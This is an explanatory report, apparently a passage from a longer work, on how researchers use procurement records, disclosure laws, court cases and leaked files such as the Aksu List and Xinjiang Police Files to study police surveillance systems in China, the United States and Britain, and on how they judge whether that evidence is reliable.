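According to this document, the platform combines records from several police systems in a database from the American company Oracle, which officers can reach only through the police's internal network. Officers can search by keyword for summaries of the movements and relationships of "key personnel", meaning people the police regard as potential threats. The platform also looks for further people through family ties, social networks and group membership.

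The document bears on whether data from China's anti-fraud app reaches the police databases used against Tibetans, which tests of the app could not establish. Turquoise Roof argues that it would be remarkable if the data did not reach this platform. But the sources it quotes from the document are the emergency-call system, criminal case records, other police systems, the files on key personnel and "other databases". The app is not named. Its data might come under "other databases", but the term is too broad to confirm this, so the connection remains a hypothesis.

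The finding about Oracle is firmer. The police specified version 11.2 or later and wanted the contractor to aim to replace it with a Chinese product, suggesting one called KingbaseES. This is strong evidence that the platform ran on Oracle in 2020 but, because the police wanted a replacement, only weak evidence that it still does. The notice doesn't establish how the police obtained the software. The Intercept (2021) found documents on Oracle's own website that implied police use of its analytics software in two other provinces, Liaoning and Shanxi. These documents are independent of the Tibetan notice and make it more plausible that Oracle was seeking business from Chinese police, but they don't connect the company to the sale in Tibet.

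### From single systems to the whole country

The *New York Times* spent more than a year studying over 100,000 Chinese bidding documents, as Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State*. ChinaFile had collected the documents and shared them with the newspaper, so the ChinaFile and *Times* projects do not independently confirm each other.

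The *Times* team found phone trackers in all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions. It also found that at least 25 of those provinces and regions had built databases of men's DNA by 2022, after a first large effort in Henan province in 2014. Sons inherit the Y chromosome almost unchanged from their fathers, so one man's sample also helps police identify his male relatives.

One good purchase record is enough to show that a province has bought phone trackers, and missing records can only make the count of such provinces too low. Growth rates and rankings are much less reliable, because they depend on the same share of records being missing in every period or place.

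In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial recognition, and whether buying it reduces unrest. They matched the suppliers in 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, which gave them 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. They compared these contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, recorded in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports.

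For each prefecture *i* (an administrative unit between a province and a county) and each quarter *t*, they estimated this equation:

AI(*i*, *t*+1) = β × Unrest(*i*, *t*) + α(*t*) + γ(*i*) + δ(*t*) × X(*i*) + ε(*i*, *t*)

The left side is what the prefecture's security agencies buy in the quarter after the unrest, and β measures how strongly purchases follow unrest. α accounts for nationwide changes in each quarter, and γ accounts for permanent differences between prefectures. X stands for local conditions such as population and government revenue, whose effect δ can change over time, and ε is the variation that remains unexplained.

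The equation corrects for much of the variation in how many purchase records agencies post. If agencies everywhere post more each year, α accounts for the increase, and if one prefecture always posts more than its neighbour, γ accounts for the difference. The results are still biased if police change their posting habits after a protest.

The estimated β was about 0.20, measured in standard deviations. About 18 more events in a quarter go with roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

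A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that the weather helped to explain. A statistical procedure picked out predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, combined with each other and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Thunder was among the most useful predictors. With this method, β rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But the procedure splits the data at random, and across 100 different random starting points the median was 0.241, so the higher estimates are less reliable than they look. Both methods still show purchases rising after unrest.

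The second half of the study offers indirect evidence that much of the equipment was delivered and used. Weather that tends to bring unrest brought less of it where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Agencies that had bought more also hired fewer police afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

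These results are averages over thousands of contracts and do not show that any particular system works. Beraja and colleagues identified AI contracts by their supplier, and their list includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so some contracts may have been for ordinary cameras. They also inferred the political motive from the timing, and say that they could not observe it directly.

### Newer purchases, mostly military

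Studies from 2025 and 2026 draw on more recent documents, though most concern the People's Liberation Army (PLA) rather than the police. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CETC, the parent of the IJOP's supplier, was among the three state-owned companies with the most contracts. Yet nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

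The 2,090 awards with a stated value were small, averaging about $256,000 and totaling $535.5 million. The number of awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May through December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives 16 percent). McFaul and colleagues could not compare the full years because some contracts from early 2023 were missing, and they warn that public notices may not be representative of everything the PLA buys.

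Requests for proposals contain more about the technology than awards, which identify suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 PLA requests from the same two years. The researchers translated them with a language model and read a large subset, checking the translations against the Chinese text. They found requests for facial and gait recognition and for tools that recover deleted data. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. A request for a prototype is weaker evidence of a working capability than an award for a finished product.

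Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because these are sensitive and no longer online, so readers must contact the researchers to check a quotation. CSET did publish the raw award data for *Harnessed Lightning*, its earlier study of 343 AI-related military contracts from 2020.

Recent evidence on police purchases is more limited. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months had called for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that police also used the models, but to a lesser extent. Reuters said in a report carried by the Taipei Times (2025) that it could not verify all the tenders.

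Turquoise Roof's *A Long Shadow* (2025) used purchase documents to show that Meiya Pico, a state-owned company, was to equip the Tibet Police College in Lhasa with a laboratory for extracting data from devices and a training system for hacking. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) combines procurement documents with job advertisements, company filings and its own tests of language models. Combining these sources makes sense because a company that wins a contract to build something usually needs to hire people to do it.

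### What the buyer asked for and what arrived

Nearly all this work relies on inferring what an agency has from what it requested. In a few cases, there is some evidence of what happened after the request.

| Buyer | Request | What is known about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Police in Fuzhou | A camera in the lobby of a Days Inn hotel | The front desk manager said the camera had no facial recognition and sent nothing to the police |
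| Police in Fuzhou | Access to cameras in a Sheraton hotel | The parent company said the local government requested footage in 2019 and that it follows local rules |
| Police in Luchuan county | Software that detects wigs and fake moustaches | ChinaFile reports only the request |
| An agency in Liaoning | Recognition of over 100 car brands, with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night | ChinaFile reports only the request |
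| Police in Xinjiang | Checkpoints that receive warnings from the IJOP | The IJOP app has a form for officers who act on them |

The Days Inn case that Qian and colleagues report is hard to interpret. The police may have dropped the plan, or the manager may not have known where the pictures went. A camera also doesn't need built-in facial recognition, because software elsewhere can search its pictures if they are sharp enough. The manager's claim that no video reached the police matters more, but hotel staff are not the best source on that.

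The Liaoning figures are accuracy targets, not measured results. A supplier might meet them on clear photographs and miss them in the rain. Some requests may be impossible for any supplier to meet. In 2017 police in a district of Harbin wanted a module that would learn from past cases of terrorism and then "classify and make predictions about all people", but a city district is unlikely to have many such cases. Albert Fox Cahn, an American surveillance expert, told ChinaFile that companies competing for contracts probably overstate what their products can do.

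The request may not have come from the buyer. Two counties in Gansu province used identical words to describe a system that would give everyone it captured on camera a daily risk score. Since middlemen write the annexes, both counties may have used the same template. The shared wording is good evidence that somebody was offering such a system, but weaker evidence that each county had decided it needed one.

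These documents are more reliable about existing equipment than about plans, because an agency that wants an upgrade has to describe what it already has and has less room to invent. Shawan county's feasibility study counted 484 existing cameras and proposed 4,791, including 50 facial recognition cameras in mosques. The lower number is the better guide to surveillance in Shawan in 2017, though officials asking for money have some reason to make their present equipment sound poor. The Tibetan document also describes an upgrade, so the platform must already have existed, but researchers still have to separate the functions it had from those the contractor was to add.

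Even proof of delivery would not show whether the parts work together. Human Rights Watch had documented purchases for "Police Cloud", a project to pool police data within each province, but its researcher Maya Wang told ChinaFile that the organization knew much less about whether the pooling had happened. Connecting a purchase to an arrest is harder still, and Wang compared the search for definitive proof in such cases to looking for a needle in the sea. In February 2020 police detained the lawyer Xu Zhiyong, who had spent nearly two months in hiding without using a mobile phone but had sometimes gone out to eat and exercise. Police may have found him through facial recognition or through an informer.

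## What do disclosure laws add in the United States and Britain?

American and British agencies also don't disclose much of their software, but the law can compel them to release records that reveal much more than a purchase notice. Outsiders can demand documents, read contract registers and official lists of AI systems, and look for the privacy assessments that British police must write. Criminal cases may reveal more.

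### What an outsider can ask for

A freedom of information request works best when the requester can name a document. In February 2026, the Washington ethics watchdog CREW asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for a memo, already known to exist, that reportedly told agents in Minneapolis to "capture all images, license plates, identifications, and general information" on protesters and others (CREW, 2026). CREW also asked for all communications that refer to the memo, which might show whether anyone acted on it.

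The American law lets agencies withhold law enforcement records if releasing them would expose investigative techniques and help people evade the law. It also protects trade secrets. It covers only federal agencies, so anyone who wants records from a city's police has to use state law. British police can withhold information that would harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, but they must weigh the harm against the public interest in release. They can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the information.

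Researchers can consult contract registers without filing a request, and the payments listed there can reveal that an agency uses data it did not collect itself. Michigan Public's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026) describes a $5 million subscription that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought from Thomson Reuters in May 2025. ICE gave its purpose as "license plate reader data to enhance investigations". A researcher who looked only for contracts to install cameras would have missed this subscription.

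Registers are less useful when an agency buys without competition, because it has less need to publish a detailed description of what it wants. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) cites data from a procurement intelligence firm on more than 280 such AI deals since Labour came to power in Britain in 2024. The buyers include councils and government departments, so the figure does not show how much police forces spent.

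AI inventories are lists of the AI systems that public bodies use. A 2020 executive order required American federal agencies to publish them, with exceptions for national security, but it does not bind local police. Britain's equivalent is mainly for central government. An inventory can show that a system exists and what its operator calls it. But the operator writes the entry and decides what counts as AI. Many policing systems use only classic statistics, so an operator could leave one out in good faith.

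Outsiders tend to want the data protection impact assessment more than any other document. British law requires police to write one before they process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It has to describe the processing, the risks and the safeguards, but police don't have to publish it.

One assessment rarely covers a whole system. The published *National ANPR Service* assessment covers the central database for automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) but not the cameras that supply it. Each police force must assess its own cameras, and a new tool for analysing the records needs a further assessment.

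The supplier may also help write the assessment. *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment Local Template* (Holmes and Imoebe, 2025), which assesses a cancer-care tool for England's health service, lists the changes made to earlier drafts. One entry reads "reviewed and updated by Palantir", the company that supplies the software. The health service's own data protection team reviewed the draft on the same day. Palantir knows how its software handles data, so it makes sense to consult the company, but the resulting assessment is not independent evidence about the software.

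### Palantir in British police forces

London's Metropolitan Police wrote an impact assessment for its pilot of Foundry, a Palantir product that combines an organization's data. Computer Weekly found that the assessment exposed gaps concerning surveillance, transparency and staff consultation. Staff consultation matters because the force has reportedly used Palantir's tools to monitor its own employees.

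An assessment can also go out of date. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the force had reviewed its assessment and had it reapproved to reflect extensions of the pilot, changes in its scope and added data. The minister, Sarah Jones, replied that police forces are operationally independent and that the Home Office, which is responsible for policing policy, neither reviews their assessments nor holds this information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026). The assessment is therefore good evidence of what the force planned when it was written, but weaker evidence of how the pilot later developed.

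Project Nectar, a Palantir system on trial with Bedfordshire Police, became public through an internal memo. Wilding and Milmo's *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* (2025) reported that forces in the East of England were using it to build a "real-time data-sharing network" that would include the personal details of victims, children and witnesses. According to Liberty Investigates' *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled by police*, the memo lists 11 types of specially protected information that the system can access, including race, political opinions, religion and "sex life".

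The memo establishes that Nectar can reach the information on this list, but not that it uses it to score or rank anyone. Any program that searches all of a force's case files will find details of people's sex lives, because the files on rape cases contain them. The police and Palantir replied that the software only accesses information that law enforcement agencies already hold, and that people outside the police have no routine access to it. This is consistent with the memo, but it doesn't resolve the privacy concern, because the system combines existing records into new profiles. The police say it can gather scattered records into profiles of suspects and victims in minutes, a task that now takes days.

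Even the fact that forces used Palantir's software had been hard to establish. *The Nectar project offers ‘advanced data analysis’*, an online copy of the first report on the project, says that numerous forces had refused to confirm or deny any link with the company, citing risks to law enforcement and national security. Bedfordshire and Leicestershire later confirmed that they worked with it. Such a refusal is not evidence either way, because a force can give one whether or not it has a contract.

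Counts of the police forces involved differ because some include every force whose data is processed, while others include only forces that do the processing themselves. The projects in Bedfordshire and Leicestershire process data from more than a dozen forces. A joint investigation by Good Law Project and Computer Weekly found six forces that had themselves processed data with Palantir software, at a cost of £7.8 million since 2023. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with Palantir that would use AI to analyse data extracted from mobile phones.

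### A search for suspicious journeys

One British tool searches number-plate camera records for "county lines" gangs, which move drugs around the country by road. Outsiders have contract notices for it, parts of an impact assessment and detailed replies from the police.

The Cabinet Office's *NPCC ANPR Analytics Tool* (2026), an entry in the British government's contract register, describes how the tool works. An analyst exports records from the national number-plate system and uploads them to the tool, which picks out "vehicles of interest" and unusual patterns. The analyst then compiles an "intelligence pack" to tell local police about opportunities for stop and search. The Police Digital Service, which buys technology for police forces, awarded the London company Faculty £527,497.50 to develop the tool's machine learning between July and December 2026.

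An earlier notice, which the procurement website Stotles lists as *ANPR Find & Profile Maintain*, records a £578,050 contract with Faculty for Find & Profile. This is almost certainly the same tool as the one in the newer notice. Three regional organised crime units use each of them, and Wilding and Hymas's *Police given AI tech to track 'suspicious' car journeys* links Find & Profile to Operation Ignition, the trial named in the newer notice. Searching the register for only one of the names would reveal about half of the £1.1 million.

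Wilding and Hymas also obtained the impact assessment by the National Police Chiefs' Council, but do not say whether someone leaked it or the police released it. According to the assessment, "it is possible that millions" of vehicle registrations will be collected, and police could use the tool for other types of crime. Chief constable Chris Todd replied that this was a small pilot with an ethics panel, that it used "a very small subset" of the data, and that the tool was not connected to the national system.

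These statements are compatible. British cameras record more than 100 million vehicle locations a day, so five million records would be less than a twentieth of one day's total. They could still cover many innocent drivers. The contract notice supports Todd on the connection, since analysts would not need to export and upload files if the tool could read the national system directly. Todd also said the police might consider other crime types if the pilot succeeded, which confirms the assessment on that point. Faculty declined to comment.

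None of this material shows which pattern makes a journey suspicious or how often the tool is wrong. The notice cites "significant increases in the success rate" of searches during the first trial as the reason for expanding it, but gives no figures. If police used to find drugs in 10 of every 100 searches and now find them in 20, they could fairly say their success rate had doubled, yet 80 of every 100 people searched would still have had no drugs on them.

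### What American court cases brought out

In May 2026 a highway patrolman in Montana stopped a driver named Kyle Olson, saying the number plate was partly obscured. Olson was charged with driving under the influence. During discovery, when each side must hand evidence to the other, he received a DHS document that gave a different origin for the stop. He shared it with the technology news site 404 Media.

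A Border Patrol agent on a "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Team" wrote the document. *Predictive policing*, a collection of Cushing and Masnick's posts on the blog Techdirt, quotes it from 404 Media's report. The agent reviewed "law enforcement-sensitive databases" for information to pass to local police, and in Olson's case saw signs of "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported in September that such teams have local police stop people who are not suspected of any specific crime.

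The agent who started this stop wrote the document for use in court, so it is strong evidence of how the stop came about but much weaker evidence about the technology. The quoted passages describe an agent looking at databases. They don't establish that software picked out Olson, and neither does the word "predictive" in a team's name. Techdirt infers that the government collects bank records in bulk and has a computer flag whatever looks suspicious, which may be true.

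The scale of the practice is also unknown. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that 404 Media identified teams in two of Border Patrol's 20 sectors, Spokane and Laredo, and that the agency declined to say whether there were others. The privacy group EPIC complains in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency also refused to say how it had acquired the financial records. The agency defended the work in statements to 404 Media. In Techdirt's unsympathetic paraphrase, it said it was being smart about hunting down criminals.

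Gizmodo describes the alleged method as parallel construction, in which police hide the original source of a case by building a second account of how it began. If police do this routinely, their stop reports will be a poor guide to how often a system led to a stop. A researcher could collect every report from the Montana highway patrol and find only obscured plates and broken lights given as reasons for the stops.

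A court case in Oregon has produced evidence about two apps that ICE officers use. In October 2025 officers in Woodburn pulled a woman from a van and, according to press reports, used the face recognition app Mobile Fortify on her. Her lawyers say that officers arrested her and more than 30 other people in a "dragnet". That December an ICE officer testified under oath that another app, ELITE, shows how many people live in an area and "what's the likelihood of them actually being there".

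The testimony is good evidence that officers have ELITE and understand its output as a probability. However, an officer who only reads the result may not know how the app calculates that probability. The Woodburn case is evidence that officers use Mobile Fortify on the street, but one scan can't show how often the app picks the wrong person.

### Exposed code, hacked contracts and search logs

Some of the most detailed American evidence became public without any law requiring its disclosure. In August 2026 the magazine Wired reported on OS Investigate, an AI tool from Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras are in more than 6,000 American communities. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* explains that Wired's reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed by Flock's login pages. The method resembles the analysis of the IJOP app, except that Flock's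 program ran in a web browser instead of on a phone.

The files contained ready-made prompts. For fourteen of them, the officer supplies a place, a period and a type of behaviour, and the tool returns people or vehicles that fit, without needing a number plate, name or physical description. One prompt flags vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another is for mapping the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and producing a detailed "workup" on three of them.

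These prompts show more about the intended use than most contracts do, but the reporters could not see the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, which might, for example, reject a search without a case number. Flock replied that the tool was still in development with a small group of police partners, that it was separate from the company's number-plate product and that its capabilities might change before a wider release. It did not dispute the features Wired described. There is therefore good evidence that the prompts exist, but not that they have been used in real investigations.

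Public records can help show how officers use a surveillance system. The organizers of the website Have I Been Flocked asked more than 6,500 agencies for logs of officers' searches on Flock's existing system, so that drivers can check whether anyone has looked up their license plate. The organizers warn that the logs are incomplete and often redacted, so a driver who finds nothing can't conclude that no officer searched for them. Flock has said officers will have to attach case codes to their searches by the end of 2026. If agencies release the codes, outsiders could begin to compare searches with the crimes that supposedly justified them.

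Hackers have also exposed American purchase records. Reader Supported News' *Hacked Data Shines Light on Homeland Security’s AI Ambitions* describes leaked data on more than 1,400 Department of Homeland Security contracts, worth $845 million in total and dating from 2004 to late 2025. Two contracts from May 2025, for about $175,000 each, were to develop devices that connect fingerprint and iris scanners to phones. Like Chinese requests for prototypes, these contracts don't prove that any officer carries such a device.

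How a document became public affects how far a researcher can trust it and what it leaves out. An agency that releases a record vouches for its origin but may black out the most important lines. A hacked file may have no redactions, but someone has to authenticate it before researchers can rely on it. When journalists write only that they "obtained" a document, readers can't tell which problem applies.

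### Correcting the official figures

Disclosure laws can also produce statistics that outsiders can check for mistakes. The best example is the statistics on national security letters, which American agencies, mostly the FBI, use to demand records about a person from phone companies, banks and other businesses. The letters usually come with an order forbidding recipients to reveal them. They have nothing to do with AI, but the same kind of check would work on any surveillance figures that two agencies publish separately.

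*An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) compares the annual figures from the Justice Department with those from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Both count requests for information, and one letter can contain several requests.

| Year | Justice Department | ODNI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38,872 | 38,872 | 0 |
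| 2019 | 64,006 | 63,466 | 540 |
| 2020 | 24,225 | 24,225 | 0 |
| 2021 | 31,825 | 39,214 | 7,389 |
| 2022 | 32,617 | 32,617 | 0 |

The researchers found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either mismatch, although the ODNI's figure for 2021 was 23% too high. They reported both to the ODNI. The Justice Department then corrected its 2019 figure, in which one component had been listed as 19,601 instead of 19,061, probably because someone swapped two digits. The ODNI said it would correct the 2021 figure in its report due in spring 2025.

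The check worked because the law required two agencies to publish the same number. But the totals for the other years match exactly, which suggests that both agencies take them from the same count. If the FBI had missed a thousand requests, both totals would be a thousand too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Bellon and colleagues therefore looked for evidence from outside the government. Companies may publish how many letters they receive, but only in broad bands such as 0 to 249. Some also publish the letters once the secrecy order ends, though these amounted to only 0.3% of the letters issued from 2015 to 2020. The letters carry file numbers that mostly rise over time. The numbers climbed faster than usual in 2014–15 and 2018–19, without a matching rise in the official count of letters. The ODNI did not comment. The FBI may have numbered letters it never sent, or the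 agencies may count differently, and outsiders can't tell which.

### Compared with Chinese purchase records

Chinese purchase records often give more technical detail. The Tibetan police database came with a 107-page description, while the British notice for the number-plate tool describes it in three short paragraphs. A researcher who wants to know which databases a system connects to may learn more from a Chinese annex than from the British register.

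British and American disclosures reveal more about how officials use a system and what they think could go wrong. Human Rights Watch relied mainly on interviews to connect the IJOP to detentions, whereas in Montana an agent's own document connects a review of financial records to a particular traffic stop. The number-plate assessment includes the risk that the tool could come to be used for other crimes, which a buyer has little reason to mention in a tender. British officials also answered questions about these systems in public.

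In both cases, the disclosures don't reveal the rule that produces a flag, so readers can't tell which journeys make a car suspicious or which transactions drew attention to Olson. A court might order the police to explain, but usually only if the person they stopped is charged or can afford to sue. A driver whom the police search and let go has no case file to read, and may never learn that a database prompted the stop.

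## How do researchers establish that leaked files are real?

Leaked police records can contain the names of people a system flagged and the reasons officials gave for acting against them, information that seldom comes out through courts or disclosure laws. But researchers first have to establish where a leaked file came from and whether anyone has altered it.

### The Aksu List

In late 2018 an anonymous source in Xinjiang sent a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees" to the Uyghur Service of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the American government. The broadcaster gave it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. The spreadsheet named over 2,000 people whom the authorities had detained in political education camps in part of Aksu prefecture. Its columns included the date of detention, the camp or cell number, the reason for detention, the batch in which the IJOP had flagged the person,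 and the reason for the flag.

Human Rights Watch published its analysis that December and listed the checks it had made. The last column of the table below shows what a forger would have needed to pass each check.

| Check | Result | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | Last modified in late 2018 | A computer with its clock set back |
| Uyghurs abroad read the names | They recognised 18 as immediate family | Names of real local people |
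| Nearly 200 identity numbers compared with an official blacklist | 2 matches | Real identity numbers |
| 20 people with listed crimes looked up in a database of court verdicts | No matches | Nothing |
| 27 Chinese mobile numbers looked up on WeChat | 14 found, most apparently belonging to Uyghurs from Aksu | Somebody's local contacts |
| Two foreign numbers on the list | One still worked, and a detainee's sister answered | Knowledge of the family's calls |
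| Two experts on Xinjiang read the file | Both thought it authentic | Genuine documents to imitate |
| Other material from the same source | Recordings from inside a camp in Aksu | Access to a camp |

A careful forger with a stolen population register could have passed several of these checks. Relatives abroad would recognise names from a register just as they would from a list of detainees, and the WeChat accounts would look equally local. These checks are good evidence that the people exist, but much weaker evidence that they were detained.

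Calling a phone number on the list was a harder test of whether it was real. Officials had written that the IJOP flagged a woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries". They recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. Ms. T's sister answered that number and said police had interrogated Ms. T around the detention date on the list, and had asked about the sister because she lived abroad. Only someone with police records or close knowledge of the family could have invented that entry, but it is just one of more than 2,000 rows.

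The search of court verdicts found none of the 20 people. If the database held half of all such verdicts, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million, and the result would cast doubt on the list. If it held almost none, missing all 20 would be expected. Human Rights Watch says only that the database is "far from comprehensive", so the result is not evidence for or against the list.

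The recordings' embedded coordinates pointed to a building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had already identified as a camp. Although coordinates are easy to edit, footage from inside a camp is hard to get, so the source probably had access to one. That makes access to the camp's records more plausible. Human Rights Watch withheld the details of this analysis to protect the source, so readers cannot repeat it.

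### Two matches in 200

The blacklist was a website run by China's Supreme People's Court that named people penalised under the country's social credit system. There were two matches in about 200, or 1 percent, which Human Rights Watch calls consistent with the rate for the Karakax List, another leaked file on detainees. The sample is so small that this is only weak evidence that the file is real.

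With two matches in 200, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true match rate runs from roughly 0.1 to 3.6 percent. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, an investigator would find two or more matches less than one time in 50. If it were 3.6 percent, the investigator would find two or fewer about one time in 40. Any rate in between fits the result reasonably well. An investigator would find exactly two matches 18 percent of the time at a true rate of 0.5 percent, 27 percent of the time at 1 percent, and 15 percent of the time at 2 percent.

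The matches are more useful than the rate. A Chinese identity number has 18 digits, which encode the holder's place of registration, date of birth and sex, so an invented number would rarely match one on the blacklist. At least two of the numbers therefore almost certainly belong to real people, although a forger could have copied them from the same website.

Human Rights Watch does not say what share of ordinary people in Aksu are on the blacklist. If that share is also about 1 percent, researchers can't use the comparison to tell a list of detainees from a list of other people.

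The staff of the Xinjiang Victims Database, which records people detained in the region, received a list of over 18,000 prisoners, apparently from 2015. According to their website, shahit.biz, they compared the prisoners' identity numbers with those of people marked as sensitive in a separately leaked police database from Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. Of 18,027 valid numbers, 16,825, or 93 percent, matched. About 600,000 people from Xinjiang were marked as sensitive, and the region had at least 5 million non-Han men. Even if every marked person had been one of those men, only about 12 percent of a random group of them would have matched.

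Both files seem to come from the police, so their agreement helps authenticate them as police records, but it doesn't show that the prisoners did what the police accused them of. The staff also found 69 prisoners whose friends or relatives abroad had testified about them before anyone shared the list. Many of these testimonies were still unpublished, so a forger could not have copied them. The prisoners also include three people who had served prison sentences according to the Aksu List, which gives the Aksu List a little more support than it had in 2020.

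### Genuine files with false passages

Someone can also alter part of a genuine file, and checks on the unaltered parts will still succeed. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) describes such a case. In October 2016 the journalist David Satter, a prominent critic of the Russian government, typed his password into a fake Google page. Two weeks later CyberBerkut, a group of self-described pro-Russian hacktivists, published some of his stolen documents.

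Several of the leaked files showed no sign of tampering, but someone had rewritten Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the American government. They cut references to Radio Liberty and expanded a list of 14 articles to 24, which made Satter seem to be paying Russian journalists and activists to attack the government. The additions drew attention to the work of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russian state media then presented the report as proof of a CIA-backed plot.

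Almost all the added articles were real, so a reporter who looked them up would have found them. CyberBerkut had also posted the report as screenshots, which lacked the original file's metadata. Citizen Lab could prove the changes only because Satter still had the original.

Researchers have no original of the Aksu List to compare it with, and spot checks are a poor substitute. If someone had altered 20 of its 2,000 rows, an investigator who checked 50 rows at random would have only about a 40 percent chance of finding any of them. Twenty false rows would hardly change a percentage calculated from the whole list, but any one of them could mislead a family about what had happened to a relative.

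A file's history can help rule out later changes. Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention* describes the list as "provided in late 2018" by its Uyghur Service, almost two years before Human Rights Watch received it. That date is probably when the broadcaster got the file. If the broadcaster had then recorded a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, Human Rights Watch could have computed the code again in 2020 and seen whether anything had changed. Human Rights Watch's analysis mentions no hash, so the only evidence that the file stayed the same is the broadcaster's word and an editable date.

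The Aksu List refers to camp areas with "common", "strict" and "strong" management. The same three Chinese terms appear in the China Cables, leaked instructions for running the camps that journalists published in November 2019. If the list has not changed since 2018, a forger could not have taken the terms from that publication.

### What other Xinjiang leaks add

The Karakax List, a 137-page PDF from Karakax county, gave researchers more to check. It covers camp detainees whose relatives had gone abroad and not returned, and includes officials' reasoning on whether to release each of 311 people. The Uyghur Human Rights Project reports that a government employee leaked it to the exile Asiye Abdulaheb, who passed it to another exile.

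The leaked file examined in *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) has no stamps or signatures. Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in the United States, matched 337 of the people named in it with other sources: local government files, spreadsheets from official websites and a leaked database from a surveillance company. Zenz also found three of the file's four camps on satellite images and searched for purchase records on them. One tender described a camp with eight buildings, which fits the images. A forger could have found the tender too, but would also have had to place hundreds of real people in real locations without contradictions.

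Other parts of Zenz's case are weaker. He argues that text cut off during conversion to PDF makes the file more likely to be authentic, since a forger would have wanted it to look perfect, but a clever forger might cut off some text on purpose. The file also matches the China Cables on how the camps worked, but the same person in Xinjiang leaked both.

Chinese state media called the list a fabrication but confirmed part of it. China Daily's *'Name list' of people allegedly sent to training centers in Xinjiang* (2020) said members of a group that China considers terrorist had "cooked up" the list. It also said that most of the 311 people lived in Bostan Street in Karakax, and that very few had been to a training centre. The newspaper had no interest in helping to authenticate the list, so its statement about where they lived is good evidence that the people are real and from the right place.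 It published no records to support its claim about the training centres.

The Xinjiang Police Files are a much larger collection, which a hacker took from police computers in Konasheher and Tekes counties. They include 5,074 photographs of people in police stations and detention centres. Each photograph's filename contains an identity number and the time it was taken. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) describes sorting the photographs by time and finding the same marks on walls, doors and metal bars in pictures taken close together. Zenz's team also sorted them by the age and sex encoded in the identity numbers and found a few obvious errors, such as a young child with an older adult's number, but no more than is usual in official records from Xinjiang.

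Zenz matched 209 of the identity numbers with outside data, including 195 with local government files he had obtained earlier. He argues that a forger would probably have used more numbers that were already public. This argument is somewhat suspect, because a large number of matches would also have looked like evidence that the files were real.

Former prisoners could check the files in ways that no database allows. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs abroad in shock after finding relatives listed in leaked police files* describes how a man named Qasim looked through more than 1,000 of the pictures and recognised Mehmutjan Nasir, his cellmate in 2010 and 2011. Qasim had kept an old screenshot of Nasir's identity card and said he was able to find Nasir's details when the files came out. A forger could hardly have known about the screenshot.

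Zenz acknowledges that someone might plant false files, built from public evidence, to discredit research on Xinjiang. This concern applies to one of the most important documents, a classified speech by China's national police chief, Zhao Kezhi. In ChinaFile, Zenz notes that a summary on a local government website repeats key phrases from the speech, but a forger could have started from that summary.

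Zenz told DW in 2022 that images are much harder to fake than documents, especially in such numbers. Image generators have since made single photographs easy to fake, so the links between thousands of pictures, times and spreadsheet entries are now better evidence than how any one picture looks. Teams from 13 news organizations also checked the files themselves, including by matching pictures to places, so the case that the files are real does not depend on Zenz alone.

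### Why people were in the camps

The IJOP flagged most of the people on the Aksu List for their relationships or communications, or for being related to, travelling with or staying with someone the authorities considered suspicious. Other reasons included studying the Quran without permission, using the file-sharing app Zapya, repeatedly switching off a phone, using a phone number registered to someone else, and being "born after the 1980s". One man was flagged for not paying rent on his land, and one woman for going to Kashgar once and staying overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013.

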